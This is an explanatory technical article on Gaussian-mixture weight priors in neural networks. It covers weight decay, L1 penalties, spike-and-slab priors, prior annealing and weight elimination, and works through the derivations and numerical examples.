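# Narrow-and-broad Gaussian weight priors in neural networks, from weight elimination to variational weight uncertainty

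## What is a weight prior, and why does a Gaussian one give weight decay?

A weight prior is a probability distribution over the weights of a neural network. It can be fixed or learned, and it assigns high probability to values that are plausible for a weight apart from the training data. Researchers use weight priors mainly to stop networks from fitting noise in their training data, and sometimes to make networks smaller. The most common prior is a single Gaussian centred at zero, which gives rise to weight decay, the practice of shrinking every weight a little at each training step. A rarer choice mixes two Gaussians centred at zero, one narrow and one broad. Nowlan and Hinton proposed this mixture in the early 1990s, in *Adaptive Soft Weight Tying using Gaussian Mixtures*, as a way to eliminate small weights while leaving large ones where the data need them, because a single Gaussian shrinks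 the large weights too.

### Weights, loss and overfitting

A neural network turns input numbers, such as the pixels of an image, into output numbers, such as a score for each object the image might show. It does this with layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a separate number called a weight, adds up the products, applies a fixed non-linear function to the total and passes the result on. Networks of the early 1990s had hundreds or thousands of weights, while large language models have billions.

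Training searches for weights that bring a network's outputs close to the known answers for a set of examples. The loss is a single number that measures how far the outputs are from those answers, commonly the sum of the squared differences. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. The learning rate sets the size of the step.

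We minimize training loss to get low test error, which is the error on examples not used in training. When a network has many weights and few training examples, it can overfit, meaning that training finds weights that reproduce every example, including noise and wrong labels, but do badly on new ones. In *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, MacKay plotted training and test error for a hundred networks of varying complexity, all trained on the same interpolation problem. The networks that fitted the training data best did not have the lowest test error.

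### Turning a prior into a penalty

The usual loss functions can be written in terms of probability. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015), which introduced the training method Bayes by Backprop, treats a network with weights $w$ as a model that assigns a probability to each possible answer. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the observed answer. If the answer is a number and the model is a Gaussian centred on the network's output, this loss is the squared error, up to scaling and a constant. If the answer is a category, it is the cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification.

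Write $D$ for the training data. The prior $p(w)$ is the probability of the weights before the data, the likelihood $p(D\mid w)$ is the probability of the data if the weights are $w$, and the posterior $p(w\mid D)$ is the probability of the weights once the data are in. Bayes' rule connects them:

$$p(w\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}$$

MAP training (for "maximum a posteriori") looks for the single set of weights with the highest posterior probability density. Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum and the maximum into a minimum. Since $p(D)$ does not depend on the weights, it drops out, and what remains to minimise is

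$$-\log p(D\mid w)\;-\;\log p(w)$$

The left-hand term is the training loss. The right-hand term is a penalty, and any prior at all supplies one.

Now let the prior be a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the same for every weight and independent between weights. For one weight,

$$-\log p(w_i)=\frac{w_i^2}{2\sigma^2}+\log\!\left(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}\right)$$

The last term is the same whatever the weight, so it drops out too. With $\lambda=1/\sigma^2$, the penalty over the whole network is $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i w_i^2$, which practitioners call an L2 penalty. Its slope with respect to $w_i$ is $\lambda w_i$, so a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ on a loss $E$ becomes

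$$w_i\;\leftarrow\;(1-\eta\lambda)\,w_i-\eta\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_i}$$

Each step first multiplies the weight by a number slightly below one, which is called weight decay. Nowlan and Hinton write the penalty without the factor of $1/2$ and give the prior variance as $1/\lambda$, but for that penalty the variance should be $1/(2\lambda)$.

With a unit Gaussian prior ($\sigma=1$), a weight of 0.1 has a penalty of $0.1^2/2=0.005$, in the same units as the loss. A weight of 2 has a penalty of $2^2/2=2$, which is 400 times as large. The slope of the penalty, which pulls the weight towards zero, is 0.1 for the small weight and 2 for the large one.

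For a regression problem with noise variance $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ in the answers, *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) writes the MAP objective as the summed squared error plus $\sigma_\epsilon^2/\sigma^2$ times the sum of squared weights, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the prior. The penalty is therefore stronger when the data are noisier and weaker when the prior is wider. Krogh and Hertz, in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, had reached the same ratio without using a prior. They studied a linear network trained on noisy answers from a "teacher" with known weights, and found that the $\lambda$ that minimises the error on new inputs is the noise variance divided by the mean square of the teacher's weights. In this setting, the best penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior whose variance equals the mean square of the true weights.

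They also tried weight decay on a real task, NetTalk, which maps English spelling to pronunciation. Their network had about 8,400 weights, and they trained it on 400 to 5,000 words and tested it on 1,000 others. A $\lambda$ of 0.00008 clearly lowered the squared error on the test words. The share of wrong phonemes also fell, but by less.

The derivation above sums the loss over the examples, so the data term grows with the number of examples and the fixed prior term matters less. Much software averages the loss instead. With $N$ examples, using a fixed $\lambda$ with an averaged loss is equivalent to a prior of variance $1/(N\lambda)$, which narrows as $N$ grows. For 50,000 examples and $\lambda=0.0005$, the implied standard deviation is 0.2.

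### Where the equivalence stops

Weight decay matches a Gaussian prior exactly under plain gradient descent, but modern networks are rarely trained that way. The popular optimiser Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of how large that gradient has been. If the L2 penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides the penalty's gradient too, so weights with large past gradients shrink less than the prior implies. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) proposed applying the shrinkage separately, in a variant named AdamW, and proved that no L2 coefficient reproduces the result. AdamW would still correspond to a Gaussian prior if Adam's rescaling were fixed, but the rescaling changes at every step. That prior would have a different width for each weight, and would be narrower for weights with large past gradients.

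Muon, an optimiser that has gained ground on AdamW since 2025, also applies its decay separately (Apte, 2026, *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*). *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.1 as the usual coefficient for pretraining language models, but this does not correspond to a prior of variance 10.

Researchers also disagree about what weight decay does in today's networks. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2023), D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained image classifiers at different learning rates. Some runs ended with the same training loss and the same overall weight size, and hence the same penalised loss, but had different test errors. The paper concludes that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer" and helps by changing the path that training takes. The experiment shows that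 the MAP objective alone doesn't determine test error, but it seems a weaker basis for "never". Removing weight decay can still do great harm when data are scarce for the size of the network. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that removing it severely worsened validation loss (the loss on held-out data) for conventional language models trained for 96 passes over the same billion tokens. That harm could come from losing an explicit regularizer or from changing the path of training.

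### What the Gaussian gets wrong

Even where the equivalence holds, a Gaussian is an odd prior for a network's weights. Nowlan and Hinton concede that it is hard to justify well in theory for multilayer networks, and that the case for it is that it works. They also note that MacKay got better results by giving each layer its own $\lambda$, which suggests that a single Gaussian does not describe all the weights.

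The trouble lies in how the pull varies with size. Apte uses a one-weight example that makes it easy to see. Let the training loss be $\tfrac{a}{2}(w-c)^2$, where $c$ is the value that fits the data best and $a$ measures how sharply the loss rises away from it. With weight decay, gradient descent settles at $ac/(a+\lambda)$. Put $a=9$ and $\lambda=1$, and consider two such weights:

- The first has its best value at 2. Setting it to zero would raise the loss by 18, so the network badly needs it. Weight decay moves it to 1.8.
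- The second has its best value at 0.1. Setting it to zero would raise the loss by only 0.045. Weight decay moves it to 0.09.

The weight worth keeping has lost 0.2 and the weight worth deleting has lost 0.01. One would want it the other way round.

The Gaussian also favors many small weights over one large one. Suppose twenty inputs carry the same signal. A single weight of 2 on one of them gives the same output as a weight of 0.1 on each, but under the unit Gaussian the penalty is 2 for the single weight and 0.1 in total for the twenty. This may help when signals really are spread over many inputs, since averaging cancels noise, but it makes the Gaussian a poor prior for finding a simple network.

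### The L1 penalty, sparsity and pruning

Simplicity here often means sparsity, the share of a network's weights that are exactly zero. Pruning sets weights to zero, during or after training, and can save storage and arithmetic. Reed and Marks (1999), in their textbook *Neural Smithing*, recommend weight decay as an easy way to get some of the benefits of pruning, because inessential weights decay towards zero and can then be removed. But weight decay doesn't make these weights exactly zero. A weight that has no effect on the fit to the data shrinks by the same factor at every step and never reaches zero, and one that has a slight effect settles at a small non-zero value, like the 0.09 above. Someone still has to choose a threshold and remove the weights that fall below it.

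A Laplace prior removes that step. The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides, so $-\log p(w_i)=|w_i|/b$ plus a constant, where $b$ sets its width. MAP training with this prior adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. This is the L1 penalty, known in regression as the lasso. It pulls every non-zero weight toward zero with the same strength, $1/b$, whatever the weight's size. *The unified maximum a posteriori (MAP) framework for neuronal system identification* (2018) points to the corner in this penalty at zero. The corner produces exact zeros because a weight at zero moves only if the slope of the training loss there is steeper than $1/b$.

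With $b=1$, the smaller of the same two weights goes to exactly 0. The larger settles at about 1.89, since the L1 penalty subtracts the same 0.11 from any weight it doesn't set to 0. Both results are better than with the Gaussian, but the large weight still shrinks. To leave it alone, the pull would have to weaken as the weight grows, as it does with a mixture of a narrow and a broad Gaussian.

### One best set of weights, or a distribution over them

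So far the prior has served only as a penalty in training a single set of weights. Another way to use a prior is to keep the whole posterior distribution over weights. Hinton (2013), in *The Origin of Variational Bayes*, starts with a prior over all possible weight vectors, multiplies the prior for each vector by the probability it gives to the observed outputs, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The network then averages the predictions of all the weight vectors, weighted by their posterior probabilities. This is called a Bayesian neural network.

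A prior that works well for MAP estimation can fail when the full posterior is used, and the Laplace is the standard example. Its MAP estimate contains exact zeros, but a value drawn from a Laplace distribution is practically never zero, because a single point carries no probability, as *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (2011) remarks. *Sparsifying Priors for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification in Model Discovery* (2021) shows the effect on 400 simulated observations from a linear model with ten coefficients and a sparse true answer. The posterior under a Laplace prior centred on the right values but was so wide that samples from it were not sparse. In *Bayesian linear regression with sparse priors* (2014), Castillo, Schmidt-Hieber and van der Vaart prove a harsher result for problems with at least as many coefficients as observations, and call the full posterior behind the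 lasso "a useless object". The Laplace has to be very narrow to push the irrelevant coefficients down, and then it does not separate truly small coefficients from those that matter. The paper recommends a prior that puts some probability on exactly zero, for the irrelevant coefficients, and spreads the rest broadly, for the real effects.

The exact posterior of a neural network can't be computed in practice, because that would require integrating over every possible setting of thousands or billions of weights. The usual approach is to pick a simple family of distributions, such as one Gaussian per weight, and train its parameters to bring it as close as possible to the true posterior. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far apart the two are. For distributions $q$ and $p$ over the weights, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is the average of $\log q(w)-\log p(w)$ over weights drawn from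 $q$. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping them generally changes its value.

Minimising the divergence from $q$ to the true posterior turns out to be the same as minimising a cost in two parts, which *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* calls the likelihood cost and the complexity cost:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D\mid w)\big]\;+\;\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)$$

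This has the same form as the MAP objective, a training loss plus a penalty for departing from the prior. But both terms now average over a distribution of weights, which smooths out any feature of the prior narrower than that distribution, such as the corner of the Laplace penalty. Once each weight has a distribution of non-zero width, the average of $|w_i|$ is a smooth function of the distribution's centre, so the penalty no longer holds the centre at exactly zero.

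## How does a mixture of a narrow and a broad Gaussian treat small and large weights?

Weight decay pulls hardest on the largest weights, and the L1 penalty pulls equally on all of them. Nowlan and Hinton wanted a strong pull on small weights and a weak one on large weights. They got it from a prior under which each weight comes from one of two Gaussians, both centred at zero. One is narrow, with standard deviation $\sigma_n$, and the other is broad, with standard deviation $\sigma_b$:

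$$p(w)=\pi_n\,\mathcal N(w\mid 0,\sigma_n^2)+\pi_b\,\mathcal N(w\mid 0,\sigma_b^2)$$

Here $\mathcal N(w\mid 0,\sigma^2)$ is the density at $w$ of a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Under the prior, a weight comes from the narrow Gaussian with probability $\pi_n$ and from the broad one with probability $\pi_b$, and these sum to one. The prior treats weights as independent, so the penalty for a whole network is the sum of $-\log p(w)$ over its weights.

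### The pull on a weight

If we know a weight's value, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it came from the narrow Gaussian:

$$r_n(w)=\frac{\pi_n\,\mathcal N(w\mid 0,\sigma_n^2)}{p(w)},\qquad r_b(w)=1-r_n(w)$$

Nowlan and Hinton call $r_n$ and $r_b$ the responsibilities of the two Gaussians for the weight.

MAP training needs the slope of the penalty $-\log p(w)$. The slope of a zero-mean Gaussian density at $w$ is $-w/\sigma^2$ times the density itself, so

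$$-\frac{d}{dw}\log p(w)=\frac{\pi_n\,\mathcal N(w\mid 0,\sigma_n^2)\,\frac{w}{\sigma_n^2}+\pi_b\,\mathcal N(w\mid 0,\sigma_b^2)\,\frac{w}{\sigma_b^2}}{p(w)}=w\left(\frac{r_n(w)}{\sigma_n^2}+\frac{r_b(w)}{\sigma_b^2}\right)$$

A single Gaussian gave a slope of $\lambda w$ with $\lambda=1/\sigma^2$. The mixture gives the same expression, but $\lambda$ now depends on the weight, because it is the average of $1/\sigma_n^2$ and $1/\sigma_b^2$ weighted by the responsibilities. For a small weight, the narrow Gaussian has nearly all the responsibility, so $\lambda$ is close to $1/\sigma_n^2$, which is very large. For a large weight, $\lambda$ is close to $1/\sigma_b^2$.

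*Sparse Deep Learning for Time Series Data* (2023) describes the mixture prior as a piecewise L2 penalty, with a "penalty region" for weights below a threshold and a "free space" for those above it. These names fit how strongly the prior pulls a weight toward zero, but not the size of the penalty, which is higher in the free space.

### A worked example

The settings tried in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* include equal proportions, a broad width of $\sigma_b=1$ and a narrow width of $\sigma_n=e^{-6}\approx 0.0025$. These widths give $1/\sigma_b^2=1$ and $1/\sigma_n^2=e^{12}\approx 162{,}755$.

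The first thing to find is the crossover, the size at which the two Gaussians are equally responsible for a weight. Setting the two terms of $p(w)$ equal and taking logarithms gives

$$w_*^2=\frac{2\log\dfrac{\pi_n\sigma_b}{\pi_b\sigma_n}}{\dfrac{1}{\sigma_n^2}-\dfrac{1}{\sigma_b^2}}=\frac{2\times 6}{162{,}754}\approx 0.0000737$$

so $w_*\approx 0.0086$, about three and a half times the narrow width.

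A weight of 0.005 is below the crossover, so the narrow term of $p(w)$ is larger than the broad term, by a factor of $e^{6}\times e^{-162{,}754\,\times\,0.005^2/2}=e^{6-2.03}\approx 53$. The narrow Gaussian's responsibility is therefore about 0.981, and the pull is $0.005\times 0.981\times 162{,}755\approx 800$.

For a weight of 0.02, the same factor is $e^{6-32.55}$, or about $3\times10^{-12}$. Even multiplied by 162,755, it is negligible next to the broad Gaussian's $\lambda$ of 1, so the pull is 0.02. That is 40,000 times weaker than the pull on the earlier weight, which is a quarter of the size.

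| Weight | Responsibility of the narrow Gaussian | Pull towards zero | Penalty, relative to a weight of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.998 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 0.98 | 799 | 2.02 |
| 0.0086 | 0.50 | 693 | 5.32 |
| 0.02 | about $3\times10^{-12}$ | 0.02 | 6.00 |
| 0.1 | practically 0 | 0.1 | 6.01 |
| 1 | practically 0 | 1 | 6.50 |
| 2 | practically 0 | 2 | 8.00 |

The last column is in nats, the unit of natural logarithms, which is also the unit of the training loss. It is easy to check by hand. At zero both Gaussians contribute to the density, in the ratio $e^6$ to 1. Well beyond the crossover only the broad one does. The common factors cancel, which leaves

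$$-\log p(w)+\log p(0)\approx\log(1+e^6)+\frac{w^2}{2}\approx 6.002+\frac{w^2}{2}$$

Moving a weight from 0 to 0.1 therefore increases the penalty by about 6 nats, and moving it from 0 to 1 increases it by about 6.5. Nearly all of this increase occurs between 0 and 0.01, and the penalty changes little from there to 1. The increase is about 6 nats because each Gaussian holds half of the probability, but the narrow one concentrates its half in a range $e^6\approx 403$ times smaller, so its density at zero is 403 times as high.

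A single Gaussian prior penalizes one large weight more than many small ones. The mixture reverses this by adding a roughly fixed penalty for each weight outside the narrow Gaussian. For example, one weight of 2 has a penalty of 8, while twenty weights of 0.1 have a total penalty of 120.

For weights above about 0.02, the example mixture exerts practically the same pull toward zero as a unit Gaussian. It moves the weight whose training loss is $\tfrac{9}{2}(w-2)^2$ from 2 to 1.8, just as weight decay with $\lambda=1$ did. A wide broad component shrinks large weights much less. With $\sigma_b=10$, the same weight settles at 1.998.

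### Changing the widths and proportions

For any settings, the fee for leaving zero is

$$\log\!\left(1+\frac{\pi_n\,\sigma_b}{\pi_b\,\sigma_n}\right)$$

The table changes one setting of the worked example at a time.

| Setting | Crossover | Fee for leaving zero (nats) | Pull on a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.0086 | 6.0 | 1 |
| 99% of weights from the narrow Gaussian | 0.0114 | 10.6 | 1 |
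| Narrow width $e^{-8}$ (0.00034) | 0.0013 | 8.0 | 1 |
| Broad width 10 | 0.0101 | 8.3 | 0.01 |

The mixing proportions mainly affect the constant part of the penalty on large weights. They barely move the crossover between the two Gaussians, because they enter it through the square root of a logarithm. The crossover is nearly proportional to the narrow Gaussian's width. The broad Gaussian's width sets the pull on large weights, but increasing it also raises the constant penalty, because it lowers the broad Gaussian's density near zero. Weakening the pull on large weights therefore makes it harder for a weight to become large, unless the proportions change too.

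*Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* tried broad widths of $1$, $e^{-1}$ and $e^{-2}$, narrow widths of $e^{-6}$, $e^{-7}$ and $e^{-8}$, and proportions of a quarter, a half and three quarters for the broad Gaussian. Across these settings, the formulas above give a fixed penalty on large weights of about 3 to 9 nats and a crossover of about 0.001 to 0.009. *Magnitude Pruning of Large Pretrained Transformer Models with a Mixture Gaussian Prior* (2024) points to the number of sensitive settings as an obstacle to using such methods on transformers, the type of network behind large language models.

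One way to choose the widths is to decide first where the two densities should cross. George and McCulloch (1997), in *Approaches for Bayesian Variable Selection*, did this for a linear regression, with the same pair of Gaussians as a prior for the coefficients. They chose widths for which the densities cross at the size below which a coefficient is too small to matter. For a single input, this size is the largest change in the prediction that one would ignore, divided by the largest possible change in the input. If a weight smaller than 0.05 in magnitude doesn't matter and the broad width is 1, the narrow width should be about 0.018. In a neural network this size is harder to choose, because the effect of a weight depends on the layers after it.

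If the two Gaussians have the same width $\sigma$, then $r_n/\sigma^2+r_b/\sigma^2=1/\sigma^2$ whatever the responsibilities are, and the pull is plain weight decay. As the broad Gaussian widens toward a uniform distribution, its pull, $w/\sigma_b^2$, goes to zero, so there is essentially no pull on a weight far above the crossover. Nowlan and Hinton point out that this case is very similar to weight elimination, an earlier penalty that levels off for large weights.

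As $\sigma_b$ grows, the fixed penalty on large weights in the formula above grows without bound. The limit would be a uniform distribution over all numbers, which can't have a total probability of one. *Variable Selection via Nonconcave Penalized Likelihood and its Oracle Properties* (Fan and Li, 2001) makes the same point about penalties in general. A penalty with zero slope at large values leaves large estimates nearly unshrunk, but it corresponds to an improper prior, meaning one whose total probability can't be one. A proper prior with no pull on large weights has to be restricted to a finite range.

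### Two places to settle

The pull in the worked example grows from zero to about 1,000 at a weight of 0.007, then collapses to about 0.017 at a weight of 0.016. Between those two sizes the penalty curves downwards, which makes it non-convex. A convex penalty never curves downwards, and adding one to a loss that is also convex can't create separate minima. With a non-convex penalty there can be several. (If the two widths are nearly equal the penalty stays convex, so this is a price of making them different.)

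The two weights from the weight decay example, whose best values $c$ are 2 and 0.1, show what happens. Under weight decay each had one place to settle. Under the mixture each has two:

| | Near zero | Away from zero | Which total is lower? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weight ($c=2$) | 0.0001, total 18.0 | 1.8, total 7.8 | Away from zero |
| Second weight ($c=0.1$) | 0.0000055, total 0.045 | 0.09, total 6.0 | Near zero |

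The totals are the loss plus the penalty, measured from the penalty at zero. In both rows, the sensible choice has the lower total. Keeping the first weight lowers the loss by far more than it raises the penalty, while the reverse is true for the second. For losses of this shape, keeping the weight gives the lower total once its best value exceeds about 1.2.

However, gradient descent follows the slope from wherever the weight starts, rather than comparing totals. With small steps, the first weight reaches 1.8 only if it starts above 0.0114. From any lower start, including any negative one, it ends up at 0.0001, because the training loss pushes it away from zero with a force of 18 and the narrow Gaussian can pull it back with a force of up to 1,000. The second weight ends near zero only if it starts below 0.0131. Only the first weight ends in the right place if both start at 0.05, and only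 the second does if both start at 0.005.

The result therefore depends on the initial weights. Common schemes draw the initial weights of a layer with 1,000 inputs from a distribution with a standard deviation of about 0.03, so roughly a fifth of them start below the crossover, regardless of the data. This does less harm in a full network than in the one-weight example, because other weights can often make up for one that is stuck at zero.

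The learning rate also matters. With a learning rate of 0.001, a pull of 800 would move a weight of 0.005 by 0.8, far past zero. For the weight to settle near zero, plain gradient descent needs a learning rate below about $2/162{,}000$, or 0.000012, if the loss is summed over the examples. If the software instead averages the loss over 50,000 examples and divides the penalty by the same number, the limit is about 0.6, which is no restriction in practice.

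Sampling from the posterior has a related problem, because the sampler has to cross between the two regions. George and McCulloch report that their sampler converges very slowly when the ratio of the two variances is extremely large, and that a ratio of 10,000 or less avoids this problem. The ratio in the worked example is about 163,000.

A common remedy is to start with a wider narrow Gaussian and shrink it during training. With $\sigma_n=0.1$ and everything else unchanged, the crossover is 0.22 and the strongest pull from the mixture is about 12. The loss pushes the first weight away from zero with a greater force, at least 16, so that weight ends at 1.8 from any starting value. The second weight ends at 0.009, also from any starting value. If $\sigma_n$ then shrinks slowly to $e^{-6}$, the first weight stays at 1.8 and the second shrinks with the narrow Gaussian to 0.0000055. Both weights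 therefore end at their lower total, regardless of where they started.

Sun, Xiong and Liang (2021), in *Sparse Deep Learning*, call this prior annealing. They first train the network with no prior, then gradually introduce the prior with its narrow Gaussian still fairly wide, and then reduce that Gaussian's variance in equal steps to its final value. They add noise to the updates and reduce it at the end. Their guarantee that this finds the best solution relies on a hidden layer with more units than training examples, which most practical networks don't have.

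*Spike-and-Slab Meets LASSO* (Bai, Ročková and George, 2020) reviews the same approach for linear regression, with two Laplace distributions in place of the two Gaussians. The procedure sharpens the narrow distribution in steps, starting each step from the previous solution. The optimization problems in the first steps are convex or nearly convex, which gives the later steps a good starting point. According to the review, this only partly removes the sensitivity to initial values.

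### Why no weight becomes exactly zero

The second weight ended at 0.0000055, and further training would not take it to zero. The prior's pull toward zero is $w$ times a finite number, so it vanishes as the weight approaches zero, while the slope of the training loss there does not. The two therefore balance at a nonzero weight, as they do under weight decay, but much closer to zero.

Suppose the loss is $\tfrac12(z-w)^2$, where $z$ is the value of the weight $w$ that fits the data best. Fan and Li show that the estimate is exactly zero for small $z$ if the size of the weight plus the slope of the penalty stays above some positive number for every non-zero weight. The L1 penalty meets this condition because its slope is $1/b$ however small the weight is. The two-Gaussian penalty does not, because its slope goes to zero as the weight does, and the same is true of any penalty that is smooth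 at zero. The two-Laplace prior that Bai and colleagues review has a corner at zero and gives exact zeros in MAP training.

As with weight decay, small weights still have to be set to zero in a separate step, but the mixture makes the threshold much easier to choose. Sun and colleagues set a weight to zero if the broad Gaussian's responsibility for it is below one half, which puts the threshold at the crossover. They then retrain the remaining weights without the prior, which also undoes the shrinkage of the large weights. The exact threshold should matter little. A weight can't settle where the penalty curves downwards, between about 0.007 and 0.016 in the worked example, unless the training loss curves upwards even more sharply. This range contains the crossover and should be nearly empty after training to convergence, whereas weight decay leaves no such gap.

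Making the narrow Gaussian ever narrower doesn't lead to exact zeros. As $\sigma_n$ shrinks, the extra penalty on a large weight, compared with one at zero, grows without bound, so the posterior density is highest where every weight is near zero, however badly the network then fits the data. The region in which the prior pulls weights strongly towards zero also shrinks towards nothing, and gradient descent from ordinary starting values misses it. MAP training with an infinitely narrow component therefore makes no sense, although the prior itself is sound and statisticians use it under the name spike-and-slab.

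Samples from the full posterior contain no exact zeros either, for the same reason as with the Laplace prior. Arnstad, Storvik and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes*, get exact zeros by putting some prior probability on zero itself and using a sampler built for such a prior. Each weight moves along a continuous path, and when it reaches zero it stays there for a random time before moving on. The share of time it spends at zero estimates the posterior probability that the weight is zero.

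## Is weight elimination the same idea?

Weight elimination is nearly the same idea. It is a slightly older penalty that also pulls small weights toward zero and almost ignores large ones. It corresponds to a prior with a central bump on a flat background, much like a narrow Gaussian plus a very broad one. But the bump has longer tails than a Gaussian, and a single setting controls both its height and its width.

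### The penalty

The psychologist David Rumelhart proposed the method in 1987, and Weigend, Rumelhart and Huberman, in *Generalization by Weight-Elimination with Application to Forecasting*, gave the first details of how to implement it. They add this term to the training loss:

$$\lambda\sum_i\frac{(w_i/w_0)^2}{1+(w_i/w_0)^2}$$

Weight elimination was meant to minimise the number of weights along with the error. The scale $w_0$ decides which weights count as large. If a weight is much smaller than $w_0$, its penalty is about $\lambda w_i^2/w_0^2$, which is weight decay. If it is much larger, the penalty is about $\lambda$ whatever the weight's size. With $w_0=1$, weights of 0.1, 1 and 10 have penalties of about $0.01\lambda$, $0.5\lambda$ and $0.99\lambda$.

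The slope of the penalty for one weight is

$$\frac{2\lambda}{w_0^2}\cdot\frac{w}{\left(1+(w/w_0)^2\right)^2}$$

Like the two-Gaussian mixture, weight elimination is weight decay with a coefficient that falls as the weight grows. At $w=w_0$ the coefficient is a quarter of its value near zero, and at $3w_0$ it is a hundredth. The pull towards zero is strongest at $w_0/\sqrt3$ (about $0.58w_0$), beyond which the penalty is concave.

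If $w_0$ is very large, every weight is in the quadratic region and the method becomes plain weight decay, provided $\lambda$ grows in proportion to $w_0^2$ so that the penalty doesn't vanish. Weigend and colleagues found that a $w_0$ of about one works well when the units' activations are also about one.

That setting is much gentler than the mixture in the worked example. With $w_0=1$ and $\lambda=6$, a large weight has about the same fixed penalty of 6 as under the mixture. The two weights from that example, whose best values are 2 and 0.1, then settle at 1.88 and 0.043 from any starting value. Under the mixture, the second weight could settle at 0.0000055, but either weight could also get stuck in the wrong place. Reducing $w_0$ to 0.1 brings back both effects. The second weight now settles at 0.0007, and the first reaches 2 only if it starts above about 0.15.

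### One large weight or two small ones

Suppose two weights connect the same signal to the same unit. Only their sum $S$ affects the output, so the training loss is the same however $S is split, and the penalty determines the best split. Under weight decay, an equal split is always best. Under weight elimination, the best split depends on $S/w_0$. The table gives the penalties in units of $\lambda$ and the weights in units of $w_0$.

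| $S/w_0$ | Penalty, equal split | Penalty, one weight only | Cheapest split | Its penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.400 |
| 1.3 | 0.594 | 0.628 | 1.01 and 0.29 | 0.583 |
| 1.5 | 0.720 | 0.692 | 1.31 and 0.19 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 1.91 and 0.09 | 0.793 |
| 5 | 1.724 | 0.962 | 4.99 and 0.007 | 0.961 |

An equal split has the lowest penalty as long as the penalty curves upwards at $S/2$. This holds until $S/2$ reaches $w_0/\sqrt3$, where $S/w_0=2/\sqrt3\approx1.15$. The paper gives about 1.1. With $s=S/w_0$, a single weight has the penalty $s^2/(1+s^2)$ and two equal weights have $2s^2/(4+s^2)$, so the single weight has the lower penalty once $s$ exceeds $\sqrt2\approx1.41$.

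When $S/w_0$ is above about 1.15, though, the split with the lowest penalty is uneven, and the smaller weight never reaches exactly zero. The penalty has zero slope at zero and a positive slope at the larger weight, so if the smaller weight were zero, moving a tiny amount to it from the larger one would lower the total penalty. For large $S$ the smaller weight ends up near $w_0^4/S^3$, so the paper's description of the second weight as eliminated is a very good approximation.

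Weight elimination, like the two-Gaussian penalty, is smooth at zero, so fitting the data usually doesn't make weights exactly zero. Ortega's (2003) neural network software *gnn_weight_elimination.c* therefore has a separate function that deletes weights below a chosen threshold.

### The prior behind the penalty

Reading the penalty as minus the logarithm of a prior, and writing $u=w/w_0$, gives

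$$p(w)\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(-\lambda\,\frac{u^2}{1+u^2}\right)$$

This is 1 at zero and levels off at $e^{-\lambda}$ for large positive or negative weights. Because of this flat tail, the prior is improper unless the weights have a maximum size, which Weigend and colleagues impose. They describe the prior as approximately a mixture of a uniform distribution for relevant weights and a "Gaussian-like" one, centred on zero, for weights that merely reflect noise.

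Near zero the penalty is $\lambda w^2/w_0^2$, and a Gaussian of variance $\sigma^2$ has the penalty $w^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Matching the two gives a variance of $w_0^2/(2\lambda)$. The paper gives $w_0^2/\lambda$, which is too large by a factor of two, and Nowlan and Hinton's variance for weight decay is too large by the same factor.

The paper notes that $\lambda$, which looks like just a weighting factor, perhaps surprisingly sets the width of the bump. It also sets the height, because the density at zero is $e^\lambda$ times the background. With $\lambda=0.5$, the bump is 1.6 times as high as the background and has a standard deviation of about $w_0$. With $\lambda=4$, it is 55 times as high and has a standard deviation of $0.35w_0$. The two-Gaussian mixture has separate settings for the widths and the proportions, whereas in weight elimination $\lambda$ and the maximum weight together determine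 the proportions. For $\lambda=4$ and a maximum of $10w_0$, about three quarters of the probability is in the bump.

Nowlan and Hinton called weight elimination very similar to the limiting case of a narrow Gaussian plus a uniform distribution. One way to test this is to choose the Gaussian and the uniform so that their penalty matches the weight-elimination penalty in its curvature at zero and its height at large weights. For $\lambda=4$, the Gaussian needs a standard deviation of $0.35w_0$, and the penalties compare as follows.

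| Weight, in units of $w_0$ | Weight elimination | Narrow Gaussian plus uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 3.35 |
| 2 | 3.20 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 3.85 | 4.00 |

At a weight of $2w_0$, the penalty in the Gaussian version has practically stopped rising, so it exerts almost no pull on the weight. The weight-elimination penalty is still rising there, with a gradient of $0.64/w_0$, so it continues to pull weights of that size toward zero.

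The reason is the tail of the bump. Apart from the constant factor $e^{-\lambda}$, the prior is $\exp(\lambda/(1+u^2))$, which expands into

$$1+\frac{\lambda}{1+u^2}+\frac{\lambda^2}{2\,(1+u^2)^2}+\dots$$

The 1 is the flat background. The next term has the shape of a Cauchy distribution, a bell curve whose tails fall off only as $1/w^2$, and it makes up nearly the whole bump when $\lambda$ is small. Each of these terms is an average of zero-mean Gaussians of many widths, so weight elimination is also a scale mixture, with a continuous range of widths instead of two.

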